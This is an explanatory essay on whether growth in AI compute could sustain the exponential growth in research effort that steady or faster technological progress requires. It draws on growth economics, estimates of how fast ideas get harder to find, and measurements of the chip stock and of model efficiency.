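# Can growth in AI compute sustain exponential growth of research input?

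## What does it mean to turn compute into research effort?

Research effort, or research input, is the amount of research work that a society does in a year, counted in researchers of constant quality. For most of history, people did all of this work. AI systems now do part of it, and how much they can do depends on compute, the computing power of the specialised chips that train and run them. Economists have long studied how technological progress depends on the number of researchers, and others have more recently begun to measure how fast AI compute grows. Combining the two lines of work lets us ask whether growth in compute could keep research effort growing exponentially, and for how long.

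### Why growth depends on researchers

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) explains this using Paul Romer's Nobel Prize-winning insight that ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use the same idea at once. Giving a million workers a computer each requires building a million computers, but a spreadsheet program only has to be written once for all of them to use it. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, but on the number of machines per worker.

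People find ideas, and more people looking means more ideas. In Jones's model, which economists call semi-endogenous growth theory, the level of income therefore depends on the number of researchers, and the growth rate of income depends on the growth rate of that number. A world with a constant ten million researchers would go on making discoveries, but its growth rate would sink towards zero, because ideas get harder to find, as Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*

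Human research effort grows slowly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) puts its growth at under 5% a year, uses 4% in its projections, and counts roughly ten million working researchers. Of the sources of this growth, only population growth can continue indefinitely, at least in principle. Education helps only up to a point. Jones gives the example of a world where each year of schooling makes a researcher 5% more productive and every researcher gets twenty years of it. Those researchers are more productive than unschooled ones by a fixed amount, but the next generation, with the same twenty years, is no more productive than the last. For schooling to produce lasting growth, each generation would have to study longer than the one before, forever.

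The share of people who do research can also rise for decades, but budgets limit it long before it reaches 100%, because the rest of the economy has to pay for salaries and laboratories. By Jones's accounting, population growth contributed only about 20% of US growth since 1950. The rest came from rising education, a rising share of people in research worldwide, and a better match of people and resources to their uses. Because these sources can't keep growing forever, Jones thinks that growth in the leading economies could slow markedly.

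### What changes when the researcher is a model

An AI model uses computing power at two stages. In training, chips adjust the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, until it performs well. In inference, chips run the finished model to produce output, and each token (a word or piece of a word) requires a certain number of arithmetic operations. Training is mostly done once, but inference uses computing power for as long as the model works.

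A trained model is a file, so copying it costs almost nothing. Running another copy requires only more chips, whereas adding a human researcher requires another twenty years of schooling. *Counting AGIs* opens with a passage in which Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, says that once training ends, the hardware used for it can run millions of instances of the model.

Copies are not the natural unit for research effort, though, since one copy may do the work of several people or of none. The better unit is the effective AI researcher. The number of effective AI researchers is the number of human researchers who would have to be hired to do the research work that running AI systems do. MacAskill and Moorhouse define AI research effort in nearly the same way, with remote human researchers as the yardstick. Three quantities then fix the number:

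effective AI researchers = compute stock × share of it that runs AI researchers ÷ compute per effective researcher

The research group Epoch AI made this kind of calculation for OpenAI in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025), though for work in general rather than research. It estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for inference, enough for around 10^25 operations a day. At 100 to 600 billion operations per token, that gives between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate estimate based on the number of ChatGPT messages came to about 20 trillion, and Epoch AI settled on a median estimate of 19 trillion.

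The harder step is estimating how many tokens equal a day of human work. People think at about 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 80 million workers. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which would reduce the total to between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Epoch AI's combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% range from 400,000 to around 300 million. An older method, which divides the available compute by a guess at the computing power of the human brain, gives only about 100,000.

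The figure of 7 million workers covers only tasks that AI could already do, and Epoch AI warned against reading it as 7 million jobs. Research also includes tasks that models do badly, and experiments that take time and equipment no matter how many researchers are waiting for the results.

The compute needed per AI researcher depends heavily on the model. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated how many agents, meaning continuously running sessions of a model, the AI chips produced from 2025 through 2027 could support. They estimated tens to hundreds of millions with the most capable models, and about 1.9 billion on the same hardware with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which needs less compute per agent. Because agents work nights and weekends, those 1.9 billion would match the working hours of 8 billion full-time employees. But more working hours may not mean more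 research, since a billion weak agents may contribute less to a hard problem than a few million strong ones.

The share of compute that runs AI researchers is hard to estimate. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and development and half for inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Neither half is the share in the formula, because the first includes training runs and experiments, and the second mostly serves about a billion users, few of whom are doing research. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume only that some significant fraction of AI resources will go to research. A constant fraction has no effect on growth, and a rise from 10% to 100% would multiply AI research effort by ten only once, because the fraction can't rise any further. The share of people who work in research is limited in the same way.

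Jones argues that population growth is exponential by nature because people, like dividing cells, reproduce in proportion to their number. Chips do not reproduce, so their number grows exponentially only if someone keeps paying for exponentially more computing power, or if the same money keeps buying more of it.

### Counting chips

The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Simply counting chips is misleading because a new chip can do many times the work of an old one, so the usual solution is to count in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) describes the calculation, which divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many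 operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. For chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds.

H100-equivalents measure how fast chips do arithmetic, but a chip that runs a model also has to fetch data from memory and exchange it with other chips, and these steps often limit its speed. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) built an index that accounts for memory and communication. Using that index, Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6x in a year in which 8-bit compute grew 2.6x. Inference capacity, the amount of model output that the chips can produce, is closer to what determines the number of AI researchers, but most of the available data are in H100-equivalents.

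Compute stock and compute additions are also easy to confuse. The stock is the total computing power in service at a given time, and additions are what manufacturers sell or operators install in a given period. Suppose the stock starts the year at 100 units and buyers install 150 more. The stock grows 2.5x, to 250. If buyers install another 150 in each of the next two years, the stock grows 1.6x, to 400, and then less than 1.4x, to 550. Additions are the same every year, but the stock's growth rate falls. For the stock to keep growing at a constant rate, additions have to grow at that rate too.

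Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that additions to capacity have grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. Luke Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that total capacity has grown about 3.3x a year since 2022. AI researchers run on the total stock. Most of that stock is new, because at growth of 2.5x a year, chips installed more than two years ago make up at most 16% of today's total.

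### The arithmetic of growth

A growth factor *g* is the number a quantity is multiplied by each year. The yearly percentage growth is 100 × (*g* − 1), and the doubling time in years is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the natural logarithm of *g*.

| Growth factor | Percentage a year | Doubling time | Total growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05x | 5% | 14.2 years | 1.6x |
| 1.4x | 40% | 2.1 years | 29x |
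| 2.5x | 150% | 9 months | about 9,500x |

A 2.5x increase is growth of 150%, not 250%. Growth rates in the economics literature are also often continuously compounded. Jones, for example, describes a doubling of chip density every two years as growth of 35% a year, though density rises by 41% from one year to the next. The two conventions hardly differ at 5% a year, but at 2.5x a year they give 92% and 150%. Using a yearly multiple avoids the ambiguity.

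MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the compute available for inference grows 2.5x a year, and that the number of copies of a given quality that a fixed amount of compute can run grows 10x a year. Growth factors multiply, so together these would let the AI population grow 25x a year. Adding the percentage increases, 150% and 900%, would give only 11.5x. Adding is nearly right when growth is slow, since 3% and 2% combine to 5.06% rather than 5%. Losses multiply too. If each AI researcher came to need twice as much compute, the factor would be 0.5, and 2.5x growth in compute would yield only 1.25x growth in researchers.

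We can use the same rule to split a total growth rate into its parts. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17x over 2024 and 2025, or 4.1x a year. The electrical power of its chip fleet grew about 3.1x a year over the same period. Dividing the first rate by the second shows that the compute OpenAI got from each watt grew about 1.3x a year.

Estimating the level of AI research effort takes different evidence from estimating its growth rate. Epoch AI's range for the number of OpenAI's digital workers spans a factor of 750. But if the conversion from tokens to workers is wrong by the same factor every year, the error doesn't affect the growth rate. It does change the date of parity, when AI research effort equals human research effort. If human effort is fixed, a tenfold error in the level of AI effort moves that date by about two and a half years when AI effort grows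 2.5x a year, and by 47 years when it grows 5% a year.

Fast growth in AI research effort barely raises the growth of total effort until AI effort is nearly as large as human effort. If there are ten million human researchers, growing 4% a year, and 100,000 effective AI researchers, growing 2.5x a year, total research effort rises by only 5.4% in the first year. The two groups are equal in size a little over five years later, and total effort rises by 77% in the year after that, although each group's growth rate has stayed the same.

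### The question in two parts

Steady technological progress requires research effort to grow at a certain rate. Once AI systems can do most research work, would the current growth in AI compute be fast enough to sustain that rate? Answering this means estimating the required rate and comparing it with the measured growth of the chip stock.

The second part concerns what happens after spending on AI compute reaches a plateau, where it grows only as fast as the economy and its share of output stays constant. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times what it spent in 2025. No industry can triple its spending every year for long in an economy that grows by a few percent, so at some point spending reaches this plateau. From then on, if the research share of compute is also constant, growth in AI research effort has to come from economic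 growth, hardware that gives more computing power per dollar, and algorithms that need less compute for the same work. How much growth would those three supply, and would it be enough?

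## How fast must research effort grow to keep progress steady?

The required growth of research effort depends on how much extra progress extra researchers bring, and on how much harder each advance makes the next one. Growth economists put both into an idea production function, an equation that gives the growth of technology from research effort and the level of technology already reached:

*g* = θ × *S*^λ × *A*^(−β)

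Here *A* is the level of technology, *g* is its yearly growth rate, *S* is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the units. Economists usually measure *A* by total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. TFP grows more slowly than income per person because people also become richer by acquiring more machines and schooling.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 3/4, twice as many make progress only 1.7 times as fast, and a hundred times as many only about 32 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. Economists call this duplication "stepping on toes".

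The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder ideas get to find as technology advances. If β is 0, ideas get no harder to find, and a constant number of researchers can keep technology growing at a constant rate forever. If β is 3.1, each time technology doubles, the same number of researchers can achieve less than an eighth of the previous growth rate.

### From the equation to a required growth rate

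When two quantities are multiplied together, their growth rates add, and an exponent multiplies the growth rate of the quantity it is attached to. Applying this to the equation shows how the pace of progress itself changes:

growth rate of *g* = λ × (growth rate of *S*) − β × *g*

Progress is steady when *g* stays the same, so the left side has to be zero. Rearranging gives

required effort growth = (β/λ) × *g*

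Each 1% of progress makes the next advance β% harder, and each 1% increase in research effort offsets a λ% increase in difficulty, so effort has to rise by β/λ percent for every 1% of progress. The constant θ doesn't affect this ratio, so a country with better universities may have a higher level of technology, but it needs the same growth in effort to sustain the same rate of progress.

Romer's 1990 model of growth is the case where λ is 1 and β is 0. Jones pointed out in 1995 that it did not fit the American record, in which the number of researchers had risen greatly while growth had stayed flat or fallen. Jones accounted for this with a positive β, and the formula for required effort growth follows from it.

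The same equation shows what happens when effort grows at some other rate. If *g* is above (λ/β) times the growth rate of effort, ideas get harder to find faster than the growing effort can offset, and *g* falls towards that value. If *g* is below it, *g* rises towards it. This adjustment may not be smooth. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) adds obsolescence to a model of this kind and proves that, when ideas get hard enough to find, the economy can alternate between periods of high and low innovation instead of settling down. However, the paper describes the parameter values behind its more complicated cycles as a theoretical stress test, so cycles are a possibility to keep in mind but not a reason to drop the formula.

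### Measuring how much harder ideas have become

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, provides the data on research effort and progress needed to put numbers into the formula. It defines research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by research effort. If β were zero, research productivity would be constant.

They measure research effort by spending, converted into the number of researchers it could have hired. For the United States as a whole, they divide investment in research and development (R&D) and other intellectual products, such as software, by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. Dividing by wages rather than consumer prices matters because researchers' pay rises as the economy grows, and a budget that grew only as fast as pay would hire no additional people. It also gives less weight to less talented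 researchers, who presumably earn less.

Research effort measured this way has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3% a year. TFP growth did not rise with it, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41, or 5.1% a year. Most of that fall comes from the 23-fold rise in effort, and the remaining factor of a little under two comes from slower TFP growth.

Tom Relihan, in an article for MIT Sloan, quotes the four economists as writing that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to sustain constant growth in income per person. The 13-year figure corresponds to the rate at which research productivity was falling. Effort grew at only 4.3% a year, doubling about every 16 years. That was a little too slow to make up for the fall in productivity, and growth in income per person slipped.

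National figures could still mislead. If the economy keeps adding new products and the number of researchers working on each one stays the same, total research effort will rise without growth speeding up, even though ideas for each product are no harder to find than before. Several economists proposed models like this in the late 1990s. Bloom and colleagues therefore also studied single technologies, where the addition of new products can't distort the results.

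Moore's law is the best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, so the output of ideas, measured as percentage improvement, has been roughly constant. The paper measures research effort as the total research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment, divided by wages. This effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so research productivity fell by the same factor, or 6.8% a year.

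The factor of 18 depends on which spending counts. Large firms do much research unrelated to transistor density, and semiconductors accounted for 75% of Intel's patents in 1970 but only 8% in 2010. Weighting each firm's spending by its share of semiconductor patents reduces the factor to 8. A broader measure raises it to 26. Counting only Intel and AMD gives 352, but this is a poor measure of research growth across the chip industry, since Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971 and its budget grew from almost nothing.

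Other fields vary more. The paper estimates that research productivity fell by about 5% a year for corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, based on the growth of yields relative to spending on research to raise them. It finds a similar rate of decline for research on reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease, using the number of scientific publications as the input. For new drugs, research effort rose ninefold between 1970 and 2014, while the number of approvals showed little trend. Research productivity there had fallen by a factor of 11 by 2007, then partly recovered, leaving an overall decline by a factor of five.

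In a sample of publicly traded firms, research productivity fell at more than 85% of them, by about 10% a year on average. *Big ideas are getting harder to find* (2017), a Stanford University summary, describes this as a need for 15 times more researchers than 30 years earlier to achieve the same rate of growth. The authors consider these data weaker than their case studies, but the case studies may not be typical of the economy, so each kind of evidence makes up for a weakness in the other.

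A fast yearly decline can occur with a low β, as it does for chips. Dividing the 6.8% decline by the 35% growth rate of chip density gives a β of about 0.2, so after each doubling of density, engineers need only about 14% more effort to keep up the pace. The same division for the whole economy, where doublings are much rarer, gives a β of 3.1, so researchers need 8.6 times the effort after each doubling of TFP. Ideas for chips have quickly become harder to find because chip density has doubled so often, even though each doubling adds little to the effort required.

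### Have ideas really become harder to find?

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge to Bloom and colleagues, who infer ideas from growth rather than counting them, so anything that slows growth looks like a shortage of ideas. Fort and colleagues match US patents to Census records of private firms from 1977 to 2021. They then measure separately how many patents firms get from their research and how much growth accompanies those patents.

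Patents per dollar of research rose, after adjusting for inflation. So did two measures that allow for quality: citations by other firms, and "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. A firm's patents also responded more strongly to its own research spending. A 1% rise in spending went with 0.26% more patents at the start of the period and 0.48% more at the end. The link between a firm's patents and the growth of its sales per worker held steady, but the part of firms' growth that patents don't explain declined.

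One could object that they adjusted research spending by consumer prices instead of wages, but using wages would strengthen their result. Wages have generally risen faster than prices, so adjusting by wages would show effort growing more slowly and patents per researcher rising even more.

A better reply is that patents and ideas are different units. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* defines ideas as proportional improvements, so a constant flow of them produces constant exponential growth. By the paper's own account, "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find*, write that they would have objected much less to a paper with that title. Firms could be producing more patents per researcher while each patent adds a smaller percentage to the productivity of the whole economy,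 including firms that only copy the idea. Fort and colleagues find a steady link between patents and growth, which is evidence against this for the firm that holds the patent, but they also suggest that spillovers to other firms may have declined. They note that firms don't patent all their ideas, and that the unpatented ones may matter more.

The required growth in research effort doesn't depend much on whether the paper's title is right about the cause. The formula depends on how growth responds to effort, and whatever the cause, effort rose 23-fold while growth did not rise. If the same cause keeps holding growth back, effort must still grow by 4% or 5% a year to offset it.

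However, the reason research gets harder matters a great deal for speeding progress up. If past discoveries make later ones harder, a century's worth of discoveries brings a century's worth of added difficulty, even if they all arrive within a decade. But if the difficulty comes from things that change with time regardless of the pace of research, such as an ageing population or accumulating regulation, ten years of fast progress would add only ten years' worth of difficulty, and a burst of research would achieve much more.

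The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* lists slower diffusion of ideas between firms, demographic change, and rent-seeking by incumbents as possible causes of the drag, and argues that millions of artificial geniuses might not produce a productivity boom if these remain. Even a very large rise in research effort might then do little. Fort and colleagues leave open which of these drags is at work, so their results don't show whether a burst of research would take less effort than Bloom and colleagues' β implies or be mostly wasted.

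### Has the average researcher become weaker?

A separate dispute concerns researcher quality. If the average researcher has become less able, effort has grown less than a count of researchers suggests.

Research effort is measured here by dividing research spending by graduates' average pay. As more of the population goes to college, the average graduate may become less talented. Average pay would then understate how fast the price of a researcher of fixed quality has risen, and dividing by it would overstate the growth of effort. The *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) tries two corrections. Adding 1% a year to wage growth reduces the yearly decline in research productivity from 5.1% to 4.1%, and β from 3.1 to 2.5. Replacing graduates' pay with GDP per person gives a decline of 4.4% and a β of 2.6. Required effort growth falls by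 about a percentage point with the first correction and by less with the second, so effort must double every 16 or 17 years instead of about every 13. For cotton, by one measure of research spending, research productivity rises under both corrections, the only case in the appendix's tables where it does.

The other worry is that the average ability of researchers falls as the share of people in research grows, because the most able people tend to go into research first. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Ekerdt and Wu (2024), who attribute about half of the apparent stepping-on-toes effect to this decline. The decline lasts only as long as the share keeps rising. It also has no obvious counterpart for AI, since the millionth copy of a model is as able as the first. MacAskill and Moorhouse infer that λ may be closer to 1 for AI researchers than for people.

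Bloom and colleagues use a λ of 1 in their main results, partly because measuring effort by spending already gives less weight to less talented researchers, and partly because duplication may matter less when effort grows gradually than when it doubles in a single year. They acknowledge that economists have not agreed on a value. With a λ of 3/4, their estimate of β falls from 3.1 to 2.4, but the ratio β/λ rises only from 3.1 to 3.2, because both pairs of values are fitted to the same history. The choice of λ therefore matters little for keeping progress at its present pace, though it does matter for speeding progress up.

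### Holding today's pace

MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that research effort normally grows 4% a year. With λ at 3/4 and β at 2.4, this supports TFP growth of 1.25% a year. Bloom and colleagues' figures imply that TFP has grown about 1.65% a year on average since the 1930s, and sustaining that rate would require research effort to grow 5.1% a year. Research effort must therefore grow 4% to 5% a year, depending on whether the target is the recent pace or the older average, or perhaps 3% to 4% if researchers have become weaker.

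This is a growth factor of about 1.04x or 1.05x. Human research effort has grown at nearly this rate for decades, but the sources of that growth run out. Any replacement for human researchers has to sustain this modest growth rate indefinitely.

### One permanent step up

A society that wants to double its pace of progress from 1.25% to 2.5% a year, and keep it there, needs a jump in research effort followed by faster growth in effort. The jump is 2^(1/λ), which is 2-fold if λ is 1 and about 2.5-fold if λ is 3/4. After that, effort has to grow by 8% a year instead of 4%, because ideas get harder to find twice as fast when technology advances twice as fast.

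A one-time jump in research effort speeds up progress only temporarily. If effort jumps 2.5-fold and then goes back to growing at 4% a year, the pace of progress doubles at first, but half of the increase disappears after about 13 years and nearly all of it eventually. The lasting gain is in the level of technology, which ends up about a third higher than it would otherwise have been, equivalent to about 23 years of ordinary progress. A single large deployment of AI researchers would have the same kind of effect if their number then grew no faster than the number of human researchers did before.

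The other partial option is to raise the growth rate of effort to 8% without any jump in its level. The pace of progress then rises towards 2.5%, but takes about 18 years to get halfway there.

### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse set the much more ambitious target of fitting a hundred years of progress at the normal rate into ten. In a footnote, they calculate that research effort would have to rise by a factor of 600 or more over the decade.

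Technology has to grow ten times as fast, at 12.5% a year instead of 1.25%. Reaching that pace immediately requires multiplying research effort by 10^(1/λ), which is about 21.5 when λ is 3/4. Staying at that pace requires effort to grow ten times as fast as normal, at 40% a year, which multiplies it by about 29 over ten years. Together, the two factors multiply effort by about 620, an average of 1.9x a year.

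A simpler check is to treat the fast decade as an ordinary century compressed tenfold. At each point in the decade, effort has to be 21.5 times what it was at the corresponding point in the century. Over the century, 4% annual growth raises effort by 1.04^100, or about 50-fold. By the end of the decade, effort must therefore be 21.5 × 50, or nearly 1,100 times what it was at the start, which means growing by an average of 2.0x a year. The footnote's figure is lower because it mixes two conventions. The formula for required effort growth uses continuously compounded rates, but the footnote compounds the resulting 40% once a year, which gives a 29-fold increase over the decade instead of the 50-fold increase that a century at 4% produces.

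Effort won't jump 21.5-fold overnight. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this and report that, without the jump, effort must grow by around 100% a year. Solving the equation continuously, however, shows that doubling effort every year from its present level produces about 82 years of progress in the decade, and that a full century of progress requires growth of about 2.2x a year. The required growth is therefore between 1.9x and 2.2x a year, depending on how one spreads the effort over the decade and compounds it.

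The parameters matter more than these details. The next table uses the speeded-up film, with the normal pace of progress fixed at 1.25% a year. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, Jones and Williams found evidence that λ is above 1/2, so the strong-duplication case is close to a lower limit on λ. Its β of 1.8 is what Bloom and colleagues' national data imply when λ is 1/2.

| Case | λ | β | Effort growth that holds 1.25% | Rise in effort for a century in a decade | Average growth factor |
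|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3/4 | 2.4 | 4.0% | 1,100-fold | 2.0x |
| No duplication | 1 | 3.1 | 3.9% | 450-fold | 1.8x |
| No duplication, graduates weaker | 1 | 2.5 | 3.1% | 220-fold | 1.7x |
| Strong duplication | 1/2 | 1.8 | 4.5% | 8,200-fold | 2.5x |
| β half the baseline | 3/4 | 1.2 | 2.0% | 160-fold | 1.7x |
| β twice the baseline | 3/4 | 4.8 | 8.0% | 47,000-fold | 2.9x |
| Ideas get no harder | 3/4 | 0 | 0% | 22-fold | 1.4x |

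Across these cases, the yearly growth factor in effort ranges only from 1.4x to 2.9x, but these differences compound over ten years, so the total rise in effort varies by a factor of more than 2,000.

The last row is close to one reading of Fort and colleagues, in which discoveries do not make later ones harder. If the passage of time alone still required 4% more effort each year, effort would have to rise about 32-fold, or 1.4x a year. Their highest estimate of λ for individual firms is 0.48. If that applied to the whole economy, a tenfold pace would take a 120-fold jump in effort instead of a 21.5-fold one. It probably doesn't apply directly, because a firm's own patents don't reflect the benefits that its research brings to others, and Fort and colleagues don't present the estimate as causal.

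All of these figures treat research as if it consisted only of thinking. Experiments also need laboratories, materials and people to run them, and MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate how the requirement changes if these do not grow at all. They give thinking a weight of 70% in research, roughly labour's share of R&D spending. The initial jump then has to be 3.7 times larger, and the growth that follows has to be 43% faster. To be cautious, they multiply a baseline of about 1,000-fold growth by ten, which makes the requirement 10,000-fold over the decade, or 2.5x a year.

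They also describe a more pessimistic possibility, which they credit to Phil Trammell. Researchers might first do the tasks that can run in parallel, until nearly everything left consists of experiments that must follow one another. λ would then shrink as effort grew. In the version they sketch, the growth of technology rises with the logarithm of effort, and ideas do not get harder to find. Even so, a tenfold pace would take about 160,000 times the effort, which means effort growing 3.3x a year for a decade. Bloom and colleagues' data cannot rule this out, because they cover a 23-fold rise in effort over some seventy years, and a century of progress in a decade would require a far larger rise in a seventh of the time.

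## How much compute growth would supply that research effort?

Research effort has to grow about 4% or 5% a year to hold progress steady, and roughly double every year to fit a century of progress into a decade. The compute growth this requires depends on how much research a given amount of compute can do, which changes each year as models improve.

### From chips to researchers

The compute that an effective AI researcher needs depends on how many tokens the work takes and on how many tokens the chips produce for a given amount of computing. Treating these separately gives

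effective AI researchers = compute stock × research share × output per unit of compute ÷ output per effective researcher

Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for OpenAI gives a number for each term, though for work in general rather than research. OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used 44% of them to run models. These produced 19 trillion tokens a day, or about 40 million per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's total of 7 million digital workers implies that a day of human work takes about 2.7 million tokens.

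Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a compact version of this formula. They multiply a firm's inference compute by the quality of its algorithms, divide by the compute that one AI researcher needs, and add the number of human researchers at the firm. This addition is valid only if AI is a perfect substitute for human researchers, which they assume.

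Because growth factors multiply, the formula also holds for growth:

growth in AI researchers = growth in stock × growth in share × growth in output per unit of compute ÷ growth in output per effective researcher

Suppose AI already does nearly all research. If only the compute stock changes, it has to grow 5% a year for research effort to grow 5% a year. If each unit of compute yields 10% more tokens every year, the stock could shrink by 4.5% a year and still support that growth. But if tokens per unit of compute stay constant and each researcher's work takes 10% more tokens every year, the stock has to grow 15.5% a year.

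The research share cannot exceed 100%. It can still rise, since most AI compute probably doesn't even go to frontier AI, according to Epoch AI. How long a rising share could help depends on how fast research effort has to grow. An increase from 10% to 100% would by itself supply 5% annual growth for 47 years, though by then society could use AI only for research. If effort had to double every year, the same increase would last just over three years.

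Efficiency must also have a limit, because any research takes some computing. Nobody knows where that limit is, but MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think it is far away, partly because language models seem to need very roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a person does. The compute stock has no such built-in limit, but growing it takes money, energy and materials.

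### Where the estimate of 25x a year comes from

MacAskill and Moorhouse get their figure of 25x yearly growth in research effort by multiplying 2.5x yearly growth in inference compute by a 10x yearly gain in the efficiency of running models. They assume that the share of inference compute used for research stays constant.

The 2.5x figure starts from the total speed of Nvidia's AI chips in service, which had grown about 2.3x a year since 2019. If companies keep the same split between training and inference, inference compute grows at the same rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse check this against revenue. AI companies' sales were growing 2x to 3x a year, and each dollar bought about 1.35x as much computing as the year before, so even a doubling of sales would pay for 2.7x as much compute. Their figure is below the 3.3x yearly growth in total capacity that Emberson measured from 2022 on.

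The 10x figure comes from prices. In late 2022, OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for GPT-3.5, which scored 65% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models. By early 2025, a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 73% and cost about $0.04 per million tokens. The price fell 500-fold in under three years. At 10x a year, that fall would take 2.7 years.

Prices are an imperfect guide to how many copies a chip can run, because they also fall when chips get cheaper or sellers accept thinner margins. Cheaper chips are already counted in the 2.5x, since they are one reason the compute stock grows so fast. Dividing the 10x by MacAskill and Moorhouse's 1.35x for cheaper hardware leaves 7.4x, which lowers the total from 25x to 18.5x. Replacing the 2.5x with the 4.6x growth in inference capacity that Li found would also count some gains twice, since part of that growth comes from better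 memory and networking, which also make tokens cheaper.

Estimates of the price decline vary widely. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports a calculation by David Roodman and Luke Emberson that the cost of a fixed level of performance has fallen about 13x a year over the past three years. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a quality-adjusted index from the posted prices of 3,208 models and found that prices fell only about 2.1x a year over 2025 and 2026. Excluding benchmarks that showed signs that models had seen the questions in training changed that yearly rate by a factor of 1.6.

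One likely reason for the gap is that Zhu's index follows prices across the whole market, while the cost of a fixed level depends on the cheapest model that reaches it. A laboratory that wanted as many copies as possible would choose the cheapest adequate model, so the faster decline is closer to what MacAskill and Moorhouse need. That decline still includes the effect of cheaper chips.

### Do gains in training make models cheaper to run?

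MacAskill and Moorhouse also give a theoretical reason for the 10x figure. Effective training compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency of training algorithms, was growing by more than 10x a year. They assume that each time it doubles, the cost of running a model at a given level of ability halves.

A footnote in the same paper derives a weaker relationship. The compute needed to produce a token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The compute needed for training is proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) found that developers get the best results by increasing parameters and data in equal proportion. A model with half the parameters then trains on half the data, so it needs half as much compute to run and a quarter as much to train.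 By this reasoning, a fourfold gain in effective training compute halves the compute needed to run a model, and a tenfold gain reduces it by a factor of only about 3.2.

The other evidence in that footnote is more favourable. In experiments with a simple board game, Andy Jones (2021) found that ten times as much training compute could replace about fifteen times as much compute during play. The one-for-one assumption lies between the two results. A board game may not be a good guide to research, so it is worth working through the calculation with the weaker relationship.

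The next table does this for current trends and for two slower scenarios from the same paper. In the conservative scenario, training runs have stopped growing by the time AI reaches parity with human researchers, and only algorithms and inference compute keep improving.

| Scenario | Growth in effective training compute | Growth in inference compute | AI researchers, if gains pass through one for one | AI researchers, if halving running cost takes a fourfold gain |
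|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current trends | 10x | 2.5x | 25x | 7.9x |
| Moderate | 5x | 2.5x | 12.5x | 5.6x |
| Conservative | 2.5x | 2x | 5x | 3.2x |

Even the lowest figure, 3.2x a year, is well above the yearly doubling needed for a century of progress in a decade, and it exceeds the 2.5x implied by MacAskill and Moorhouse's more cautious requirement. The weaker relationship therefore undermines their conclusion much less than a halt in the growth of inference compute would. Without that growth, the conservative case would give only 1.6x a year.

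### More copies or longer thought

An AI company can use efficiency gains to run more copies of a model, run a more capable model, or let each copy produce more tokens before it answers. Companies have done a lot of the last two. Zhu found that the price of a completed task had not fallen, because token use by reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, grew faster than token prices fell. If that held for research, the number of completed research tasks would grow only as fast as spending, despite the efficiency gains.

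But buyers chose the longer answers when they could have bought cheaper ones. According to estimates Stewart reports, the hardware that could run 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro could run only 30 to 60 million on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anyone who runs an agent on Fable 5 could use the same hardware to run at least 30 on DeepSeek V4 Pro, so they presumably think the better work is worth it. Counting completed tasks leaves out this extra value if the tasks have become harder or the answers better.

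MacAskill and Moorhouse use this reasoning to argue that 25x is an underestimate. If companies put their gains wherever they are most productive, they will choose smarter models or longer thought only when these add more research than extra copies would. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that in some fields exceptional human researchers are hundreds of times more productive than their peers, even though people differ only modestly in brain size and education.

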